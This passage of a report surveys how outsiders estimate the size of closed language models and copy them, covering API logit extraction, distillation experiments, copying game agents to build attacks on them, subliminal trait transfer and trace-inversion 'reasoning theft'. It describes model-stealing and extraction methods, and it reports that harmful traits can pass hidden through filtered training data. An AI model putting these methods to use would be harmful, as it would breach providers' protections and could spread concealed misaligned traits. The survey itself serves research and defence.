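Both methods relied on features that OpenAI and Google offered at the time, which showed customers some token probabilities and let them make chosen tokens more or less likely. Carlini's group warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The group also proposed a defence that would mislead rivals by adding dummy directions to the last layer. They used it to make GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

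Later work suggests that going further would be hard. Most current models rescale their internal numbers to a fixed overall length just before the last layer, which confines the logits to the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse. Someone who could fit that surface would know the last layer more precisely. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) reports that this is possible, but impractical for sufficiently large models with known methods. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) reports that the number of queries needed grows with the cube of the model's width, so a model four times as wide takes about 64 times as many.

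Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath the last one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that much about those layers cannot be inferred from a model's outputs. In a toy network, seven-eighths of the possible changes to the 2,048 parameters of one inner layer had no effect on any output. The exact fraction means little for real models, because the toy's inputs used only 8 of its 64 internal dimensions, which left most of the layer idle. Still, the result shows that shuffling a network's units is not the only way to get identical behaviour from different parameters.

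### Estimating size after the fixes

Most commercial providers now reveal at most the probability of the token the model produced, and no longer let customers adjust the probabilities of other tokens. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tested how much an outsider could still learn. They estimated width by finding prompts that led a model to produce the same set of tokens, then comparing the probabilities across prompts. They estimated depth (the number of layers) and total parameters from response time.

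On 32 open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, the width estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average, even when the width was known accurately. With an error of that size, a model with 30 billion parameters could be estimated at 14 billion or 46 billion.

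The width estimates needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as Carlini's method. At $1 per million tokens, the median of 4 × 10¹¹ would cost $400,000. The providers' fixes made the attack much more expensive and less accurate, but not impossible. Ellis and colleagues also ran their tests on models they hosted themselves, whereas a commercial service may split a model across many machines and serve other customers at the same time, which would disturb the timing. GPT-6 Astra does not offer token probabilities, so the method could not estimate its width, and without the width it could not estimate the depth or size.

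Testing a model on obscure facts is a cheaper way to estimate its size. A model can't work out the year a minor museum opened, so it has to have stored the answer, and larger models can store more. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity and put them to 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, to learn how the score rises with size. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of predictions were within a factor of two of the true size and 86% were within a factor of three. Reasoning tests are a poor measure of size because better training raises the scores of models that haven't grown. In Li's data, models of a given size gained about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

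For closed models the method gives wide ranges. Li estimates that GPT-5 Pro has about 2.1 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 657 billion to 6.7 trillion. Refusals also bias the estimates downward. Models that differ tenfold in size score about 15 points apart, so a model that declines to answer 5% of the questions, when it could have got them right, looks about half as big as it is. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. He attributes the fall to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds. The developers do not disclose these sizes, so outsiders cannot check the estimates. Li works at the company Pine AI, and the paper is a preprint.

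A follower may care more about which of two models is larger than about their exact sizes. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, compares model sizes by giving models fragments of well-known texts and checking how often they predict the next token correctly. The method reproduced the order of models within companies' product ranges. It also suggested that some developers had made their models much larger from one generation to the next, while others had kept theirs under a strict size limit. That is a useful hint for a follower deciding whether to use its computing power for a larger model or for better training.

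### Testing and comparing behaviour

A customer can investigate a model's behaviour without knowing its parameters, by changing one feature of a task and keeping the rest fixed. Suppose a tester prepares 100 programs, each with a login fault in auth.py and a comment that points to that file, and the model opens auth.py first in 90 of them. When the tester changes the comments to blame a different file, the number falls to 55. The drop of 35 percentage points is well outside the margin of error of about 11, so the comments clearly influence which file the model opens first.

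The tester has found a weakness and a result to beat. A rival could include misleading comments in its own practice problems and see whether its model does better than 55. The rival still would not know why the other model trusts comments. The cause could be the training data, the scoring of attempts in reinforcement learning, or instructions that the seller adds to every request without showing them to the customer. Some researchers try to recover the model's hidden reasoning, which might narrow down the cause.

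Full token probabilities can distinguish between some of these explanations. Finlayson and colleagues observed that if a model's logits change but stay in the same low-dimensional space, the last layer is probably unchanged, so the seller has either changed its hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. If the space itself changes, the seller has probably retrained the whole model. In tests on saved versions of small open models, they could match an output to the exact version that produced it. A rival with this access could have seen when a leader replaced its model and when it only adjusted the instructions, but the API restrictions that hide a model's width now prevent this too.

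Testing one feature at a time finds only the differences that someone thought to look for. Researchers have therefore built tools that compare two models' answers and describe the differences automatically. *VibeCheck* (2024) looks for qualitative traits, which could include a habit of ending every answer with a summary. It scores each trait by how well judges agree on whether an answer has it, how well it identifies which model wrote the answer, and how well it predicts which answer people prefer. The last score is the most useful to a competitor, because it shows which traits are worth copying.

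Some tools for comparing models need more access than a competitor has. *BehaviorBox* (2025) finds the kinds of passage where one model predicts words better than another, but it needs the probabilities both models give to the same text. The method in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares two models' internal activity, so it requires both models' parameters.

Specialised tools may not offer much advantage. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of describing differences in behaviour between models. One uses a language model to describe them in words, and the other uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They judged the descriptions on how well they generalised and how interesting and abstract they were. An improved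 version of the language-model method did about as well as the sparse autoencoder method, and its descriptions were usually more abstract. A competitor's engineers would learn what to aim for from an abstract description such as "more cautious with other people's files", but not how to train a model to behave that way.

Wrong answers can show how two models are related, because independently trained models almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. Li found that when GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, as one would expect if they shared parameters. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, each release shared fewer than 10% of its wrong answers with the one before, which is consistent with OpenAI having retrained the model each time. Those comparisons rest on only 11 to 48 questions each, and Li calls them suggestive. Provenance tests check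 for similar overlaps between different companies' models.

A more ambitious approach is to infer what a model's training rewarded. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models to do this. One method it describes treats the reward as a weighted sum of features and looks for weights that fit the observed behaviour. A competitor could try to train its own model on the inferred reward, but many rewards fit the same behaviour, so it could not be sure it had found the right one.

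### Copying agents that play games

It is more realistic to aim for a working copy when the target is a small agent trained by reinforcement learning to play a video game. An observer can record what is on the screen and which of a few moves the agent makes, and there is no hidden reasoning in between. Behzadan and Hsu (2019) showed in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* that someone who can query such an agent can train a replica to imitate its recorded moves. They then used the replicas to develop attacks on the original agents.

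Chen, Guo and Zhang (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, also tried to find out how the agent had been trained. They built a classifier that identified the family of training algorithm from the agent's actions alone, then trained a copy with an algorithm from that family. They describe the copying as precise. Attacks on the original succeeded significantly more often when the researchers had a copy, and the copying worked even on agents that carried watermarks meant to expose it. It is unusual for an agent's behaviour to reveal something about its training method as well as its skill. However, a classifier can only choose among the families it has learned to recognise, so it would not have identified a new algorithm that the developer had kept secret.

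A copy and its original tend to make similar mistakes, so an attack that works on the copy may also work on the original. An attacker who holds the copy's parameters can calculate which small change to the screen would most disturb its play, then try the same change on the original. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) reports that most ways of extending these attacks to closed agents rely on imitation. It also describes a method that uses only observations of the agent's play to estimate how much reward the agent can expect from each move.

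The copy may not need to be close to the target. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained an attack on 40,000 recorded runs of substitute agents and used it against a target agent in the Atari games Pong and Qbert. It made little difference to how well the attack worked whether the recordings came from one substitute or from two or three trained with different algorithms, although the attack took longer to become stable with several. An attacker can also look for weaknesses without a copy by playing against the target directly, as researchers have done with Go programs.

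A weakness found by probing can show a rival's engineers where a better system would stand out, but they still have to build that system and check that their own agent doesn't have the same fault.

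## Experiments in training on a stronger model's outputs

### Cheap imitation in 2023

In March 2023 a group at Stanford imitated an OpenAI model for less than $600 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). The group started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used them as examples to get 52,000 more from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They then made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on the results. The data cost less than $500, and the training took three hours on eight chips. Five of the researchers compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred Alpaca's answer in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89.

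This was weak evidence of parity. With so few comparisons, Alpaca's true share of wins could have been from about 43% to 58%. The test prompts came from the same earlier project as the 175 starting examples, and the announcement reports no check for overlap between training and test. It also gives no score for LLaMA before fine-tuning, so the gain is unknown. Taori and colleagues warned that Alpaca seemed to make things up more than its teacher did. For instance, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which the city has not been since 1974.

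Other teams soon made stronger claims. Vicuna's developers said their imitation model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested that conclusion. The researchers collected ChatGPT's answers from the web, including about 50,000 conversations that users had shared, and fine-tuned models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers compared these models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. The researchers had removed any prompts that closely resembled the training data. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

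Automatic tests gave a very different result. The researchers tested the models on exam questions, short programming tasks and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. On every test, students trained on the broad collection did no better than the base model they started from, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did. A student could improve on one test if its training data resembled that test. To make such data, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, starting from ten of the benchmark's own.

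| Training data | 7B student, Natural Questions score | 13B student, Natural Questions score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 examples in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so training on the narrow data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger base model and its teacher. However, some of the contrast may come from the form of the answers. The test counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, and the researchers had asked ChatGPT to keep the 6,000 answers to a few words. A student model that had learned to chat could give the right answer in a longer reply and still lose the point. Gudibande and colleagues mention this conflict between conversational training and the tests.

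The researchers traced the high human ratings to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. A student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The student also picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and closing summaries. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the student produced a tidy list of differences that was completely wrong. A crowd worker without the relevant training could easily miss that. The researchers also gave the workers no programming prompts, because the workers could not judge them reliably. When the researchers used GPT-4 as a judge, it was misled by much the same things.

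The researchers thought that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. They concluded that a company with a much better base model is fairly safe from imitation, but that developers with equally good base models can easily copy each other's manner and behaviour. Many readers remember only the first conclusion, though the second is closer to the position of a well-funded follower.

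### Students of reasoning models

Two years later, students learned much more from outputs that included reasoning traces. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that shows its full reasoning trace, and six smaller models trained on its outputs. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made the smaller models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. AIME is an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

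| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
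| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model without long reasoning, but it was far behind on science and programming. Its 33.8% on GPQA Diamond is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A small model can evidently learn to work through a competition problem, but it has little room for the facts that science questions need. The 70B Llama student did slightly worse on AIME than a Qwen student less than half its size, which suggests that the base model's training also affects how much it can learn.

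It is unclear whether the models had already seen these test problems in training. The 2024 competition took place almost a year before DeepSeek published, and the company acknowledges that related problems may have been in the models' pre-training data. R1 solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 competition, which it could not have seen, so memorised answers can't account for most of the teacher's ability, but the students' scores come from the 2024 competition. DeepSeek also compared the students with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not with the same models before fine-tuning. A related model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scores 26.7% on AIME 2024, which gives a rough idea of where the 32B student began.

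The paper's most useful comparison is between copying and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps by reinforcement learning alone, on mathematics, programming and science. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%. The model trained on R1's outputs also scored 7 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench. When each model answered every AIME problem 64 times and only its most common answer counted, the R1-trained model scored 83.3% and the other 60.0%. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also found that training on a small number of a stronger model's examples could beat reinforcement learning alone on the same base model. The distilled models more often tried several approaches to a problem and commented on their own progress.

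The comparison favours copying because it leaves out the cost of R1. Its result also depends on the size of the base model. The same reinforcement-only method raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's own 671-billion-parameter base model from 15.6% to 77.9%, but produced no meaningful improvement in early trials with a 7B and a 16B model. A follower with a small model may therefore have no good alternative to copying, while one with a very large model can achieve most of the improvement without a teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond present abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

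Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, got a large gain from fine-tuning a model on 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They then dropped the questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and picked 1,000 from the rest, covering 50 fields and favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model then solved 15 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, up from 8, while Gemini solved 18. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. The researchers had removed training questions that shared a run of eight words with any test question, but the pool included AIME problems from earlier years.

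The student solved 17 AIME problems when the researchers added the word "Wait" to its reasoning to stop it from finishing early. That part of the improvement came from extra thinking time, not from the teacher.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. A student trained on a random 1,000 from the same pool solved 11 of the 30 problems. Training on all 59,000 took 56 times as much computing and produced a student that solved 16, one more than the student trained on the chosen 1,000. That difference means little, because the researchers' 95% interval for it runs from 13 percentage points worse to 20 points better for the full set.

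Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces ended in a correct answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn how to reason. They suggest that the result was possible because the base model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pre-training, and the thousand examples merely activated an ability it had. If they are right, the result depended as much on Qwen as on Gemini, and a rival with a worse base model could not expect the same improvement.

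Several things besides reasoning traces changed between 2023 and 2025, which could also explain the difference in results. The base models were much better, and the tests now rewarded working through a problem more than recalling a fact. DeepSeek's students were also trained on more data. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the amount at around 4 billion tokens, 27 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used, though the *s1* result shows that such quantities aren't always necessary. Isolating the effect of the traces requires students that differ only in whether they were trained on the traces, and OpenAI has since compared full traces with summaries.

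Traces also differ in quality. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3.3-70B on 100,000 traces from a new trillion-parameter model produced better students than training them on R1's 800,000. The new model's developers ran the comparison themselves, and they attribute the result to how clearly their traces divide the reasoning into steps. If the result holds up, a follower could learn more from each query as leaders' models explain their reasoning more clearly, provided the follower can still see that reasoning.

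### Correction from a teacher, and mixed pipelines

The best-known measurement of on-policy distillation is in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which compares two ways of improving an 8B model already trained on a larger model's answers. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour). On-policy distillation from a larger Qwen model raised the same starting model's score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, and it beat reinforcement learning on all six tests.

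The 1,800 hours can't include training the teacher, which Alibaba already had. The AIME 2024 problems had also been public for more than a year by the time of the report, though that applies equally to both methods. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a similar recipe, which according to Hugging Face matched the lab's own reinforcement learning results with a fraction of the computing.

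A model can get better at solving problems on its first attempt while becoming able to solve fewer problems overall. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested for this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. On-policy distillation raised a 1.7B Qwen base model's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 4.2% to 12.0%. But with 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 70.0% of the problems at least once, while the distilled model solved 53.3%.

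The results at 1,024 attempts are less convincing than those at 128. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer to 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts, but only 12% in 128 attempts. At 128 attempts, the original model was still ahead, by 42.9% to 37.0%. This fits the theory that on-policy distillation concentrates a student on a few of the teacher's ways of answering.

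For a follower that plans to continue with reinforcement learning, the loss of range may not matter much at first. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question in its runs, and with 16 attempts the distilled model was still ahead, at 27.3% to 22.0%. The loss also doesn't always appear. In Alibaba's experiment, the model solved 90.0% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts before further training, 93.3% after on-policy distillation, and 90.0% after reinforcement learning. But the rise is only one problem, and a model that already solves 90% has little range left to gain.

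Most developers use several of these methods together. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models whose developers published the parameters, training data and code. The reasoning version went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning. It improved at every stage, and a longer run of reinforcement learning improved the 32B model again, so evidently the later stages could still improve on what imitation had achieved. Because the pipeline included some distillation, Epoch AI treats Olmo 3's reported sixfold saving in training tokens as an upper limit on what copying contributed.

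The Olmo team also trained a separate set of models by reinforcement learning straight from the base, with no examples to imitate. They removed overlaps between the practice problems and the base model's training text. This addresses a doubt about every study in this area, which is that a base model from 2025 was trained on much of the internet, including reasoning traces people post there, and so may already have learned from such examples. To address the same doubt, DeepSeek repeated its experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on the 2025 competition, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This suggests that a model can learn to reason by trial and error without a teacher, though at this size it scored far below the 55.5%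 that R1's 7B student reached on AIME 2024.

### Coding agents

Researchers usually test coding agents on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks made from real bugs in open-source software. An agent succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests.

*SWE-OPD* (2026) applied on-policy distillation to a coding agent. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted 5,000 training tasks from a separate collection, and the larger Qwen3.6-27B graded what it did. The gains were modest:

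| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.9 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 35.9 | 37.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 43.0 | 45.2 |

Each score is the average percentage of tasks solved over four runs. Fine-tuning the same student on recordings of the teacher's own runs made it worse, as one would expect from the compounding-error argument. The comparison was unfair, though, because the recordings included runs in which the teacher had failed or run out of room. A competitor would certainly filter these out, and *SWE-OPD* acknowledges that keeping only the successful runs would probably recover part of the difference.

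Several studies of recorded runs suggest that the best agent isn't always the best teacher. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) collected 8,100 successful runs from each of several teachers on the same set of command-line tasks, and trained the same student models on each collection. Some teachers with higher benchmark scores produced weaker students. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best teacher, and the paper favours an explanation it calls environment-grounded supervision, meaning roughly that the recorded actions respond to what the terminal shows. Longer runs with more errors to recover from did not explain DeepSeek's advantage. Its longest successful runs produced worse students than its shortest, and it was still the best teacher after the researchers removed every run that contained an explicit error message.

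*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) also found that the strength of the teacher made little difference. Teachers used privileged information about each task to prepare examples for Qwen2.5 coding models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The method raised scores on two versions of SWE-bench compared with simply keeping runs that passed the tests. The gain was almost the same whether the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-480B or GLM-5, which the paper treats as weaker, with results within 0.2 points of each other.

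Both designs remove a strong teacher's main advantage, which is that it can solve tasks a weaker one can't. Solutions to those tasks are the examples a follower would most like to have. One design compares teachers only on tasks they have all solved, and the other tells them something about the solution in advance. The studies suggest that on tasks several models can solve, a follower loses little by learning from an open-weight teacher. If so, cutting off the follower's access to the leader's model would slow it down mainly on the hardest tasks.

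Training on a strong model's outputs can fail because of how they are formatted. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) trained students on runs in which a teacher only had to find where a fault was, then tested them on SWE-bench, where they had to fix faults. Successful runs by Claude and Qwen3-235B helped, but successful runs by OpenAI's o3-mini on the same tasks made the student worse. o3-mini often wrote its reasoning in one turn and called a tool in the next, so the student learned to produce turns that contained only thinking, and stopped calling tools. When the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it, the same runs became useful.

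The *Hybrid-Gym* result is closer than most to a competitor's situation. Claude is a closed model from a different company, and the student learned from its recorded runs without access to its output probabilities. The skill also carried over to a task that the runs didn't contain. But a competitor that collected o3-mini's runs and trained on them without checking them first would have spent money and made its own model worse.

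### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that aren't visible in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait did not change in this way. The researchers got similar results with code and reasoning traces, and found that harmful tendencies could also pass to a student.

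The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model. To see why, suppose a toy model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. The way it continues number sequences depends on N = *a* + 2*b*, and its liking for owls depends on O = 2*a* + *b*. The quickest way to raise O is to increase *a* twice as fast as *b*, so a developer who wants an owl-loving teacher might end up with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1. This raises O to 0.5, but it also raises N to 0.4.

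A student with the same base now trains only on numbers, until its N is also 0.4. The quickest way to get there is to increase *b* twice as fast as *a*, which gives *a* = 0.08 and *b* = 0.16. The student's O is then 0.32, so it has acquired most of the teacher's liking for owls without training on any text about them. Suppose another student has a different base, with the same N but O = 2*a* − *b*. The same training gives the same *a* and *b*, so its O is 0.16 − 0.16 = 0.

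Real models have billions of parameters, but the reasoning is similar. Let Δ be a small change that turns the base model into the teacher, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training data respond to changes in the parameters. One small step of training the shared base to match the teacher's outputs, with a squared-error loss, changes the student's parameters in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

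Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

which can't be negative. Whatever the data are about, the student moves towards the teacher or, if the teacher's change has no effect on those outputs, stays where it is. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single small step. It gives no guarantee for a student that started from different parameters, because then Δ is not a change to the student's base at all.

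Companies that pre-train their own models have different base models, so a rival shouldn't expect to inherit a leader's hidden traits in this way, whether good or bad. It gets what the text contains, including visible habits. Gudibande and colleagues found, for example, that students built on LLaMA became less toxic as they copied ChatGPT's way of declining requests. Useful skills can also pass between different base models if the text demonstrates them, as reasoning did from Gemini to Qwen and from R1 to Llama.

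Shared bases are common inside a company, where developers often merge several versions of one model. Hugging Face describes other cases where developers use an earlier version of the student as the teacher, to restore abilities that later training has weakened. Hidden traits could easily pass between models in such a pipeline. Two start-ups that fine-tune the same open-weight model also share a base, so if one trains on the other's outputs, its model might pick up traits that are not visible in those outputs.

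### From small students to frontier followers

A student model most easily picks up its teacher's visible habits, followed by methods for solving problems whose answers can be checked. It picks up broad knowledge poorly, even when a company is copying its own model. Epoch AI notes that human voters preferred GPT-5 to OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, yet OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tests that require recalling many facts. Judges in 2023 missed similar gaps, though the mini models are far better than Alpaca was. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and do less well elsewhere, in which case the scores in most of these experiments would overstate the students' abilities.

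A competitor at the frontier has an advantage over the small students in these experiments, because its model may be nearly as large as the leader's and so have room for knowledge that a 7B model lacks. Among the models trained on R1's outputs, larger ones did steadily better on science questions, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Experiments on small students may therefore underestimate how much a large company can copy.

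In other respects the experiments overestimate how much a follower can gain by copying. Most of the students began far below their teachers, where large gains came easily. The *s1* student started 10 AIME problems behind Gemini and made up 7 of them. A follower that is only slightly behind learns less from each example, as Busbridge and colleagues found with their larger students. The teachers also revealed an unusual amount. R1 showed its full traces, as Gemini did for the *s1* researchers, and the on-policy experiments with Qwen used the teacher's probabilities. A company copying a leading closed model in 2026 gets only answers, tool actions and summaries.

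The models these experiments start from have also changed. Alibaba had already trained its small Qwen3 models to imitate larger ones, and may have done the same with their successors. When a 2026 experiment adds 4 points to such a student, it measures only the gain from further imitation. The total gain from copying could be much larger.

The most informative test for a large follower would be to give two copies of a strong base model the same amount of reinforcement learning, after training only one of them on a leader's outputs, and then compare the two on problems written later. DeepSeek compared copying against reinforcement learning, but it trained its published student models only by copying. Alibaba started both of its runs from a model already trained on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI expects followers to need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own in any case, so they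 most need to know how much of an advantage imitation still gives them after that training.

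## Experiments in hiding reasoning and altering outputs

A provider that wants to sell a model's answers without helping competitors copy the model has two main options. It can hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do, or change the text it releases so that a student model trained on that text learns less. Researchers have tested both by training student models on the output that competitors would still see.

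### What the hidden reasoning adds

On 20 November 2026 OpenAI described an internal study of how cyber skills pass from a teacher model to a student model. The study tested how much more a student learns from the teacher's exact reasoning traces than from what customers normally see, which is final responses, summaries of the reasoning and tool interactions. Every training run started from the same pretrained model. The teacher worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to the Spanish news site OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

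After supervised fine-tuning, the students trained on exact traces usually did better than those trained on visible material. After further training, they did better only at the largest compute budget tested and did worse at smaller ones. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the further training was reinforcement learning, and the budget was for inference, meaning the computing a finished model may use on a task. The results may have reversed because exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which is a handicap if it uses up its budget before it finishes.

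OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of skills useful in cyberattacks. The results are consistent with this, since people tend to give models large budgets for the hardest tasks. But the results also suggest that a follower that does its own reinforcement learning can manage fairly well without the traces. Neither press account gives scores, so the size of the remaining advantage is unclear. The study measures what the traces add to the visible material, not how much the students learned from the visible material itself.

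*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), an independent study in mathematics, found even less benefit from exact traces. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model. One copy of the student trained on the teacher's full traces. For another copy, one model summarised the traces, leaving out the full derivations, and a weak model expanded the summaries into reasoning again. The copy trained on expanded summaries was behind after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the two performed essentially the same, and both were ahead of a copy that had never learned from the teacher.

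Those comparisons use two sets of fairly hard problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, training on the expanded summaries sometimes caused the student model to lose more of its earlier ability than training on the full traces did.

Javaheri and colleagues explain the result by what each kind of training rewards. Fine-tuning heavily penalises the student for leaving out approaches, so it spreads its guesses over many, including some unreliable ones. The student may still often fail on its first attempt, but it becomes more likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, which gives reinforcement learning successes to reinforce. A student trained on summaries can therefore start well behind one trained on full traces and still catch up. If the student trained on summaries solves a problem in 10% of attempts and the other in 30%, both will usually succeed at least once in a batch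 of 16.

In almost every model the researchers tried, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone on the same questions, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. DeepSeek had found that distillation alone beat reinforcement learning alone when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's outputs. This may be because R1 was a far stronger teacher than a 14B Qwen model. The Oxford and Tübingen researchers had the resources for reinforcement learning after distillation only with students of up to 3 billion parameters, and they tested only mathematics, so their result is suggestive at best for a frontier follower.

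### Reasoning reconstructed from answers

A rival can copy a teacher model without seeing its actual reasoning, as long as the rival has some reasoning that is good to train on. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write detailed, plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and, if available, a summary, a method they call trace inversion. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and its answers and summaries for 10,000 questions cost $173.

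The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of problems each solved on MATH-500 and on JEEBench, a set of exam problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The "weak model" is DeepSeek's 1.5B-parameter student of R1.

| Training data | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
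| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Reasoning reconstructed by a model that learned from R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| Reasoning reconstructed by a model that learned from the weak model | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |

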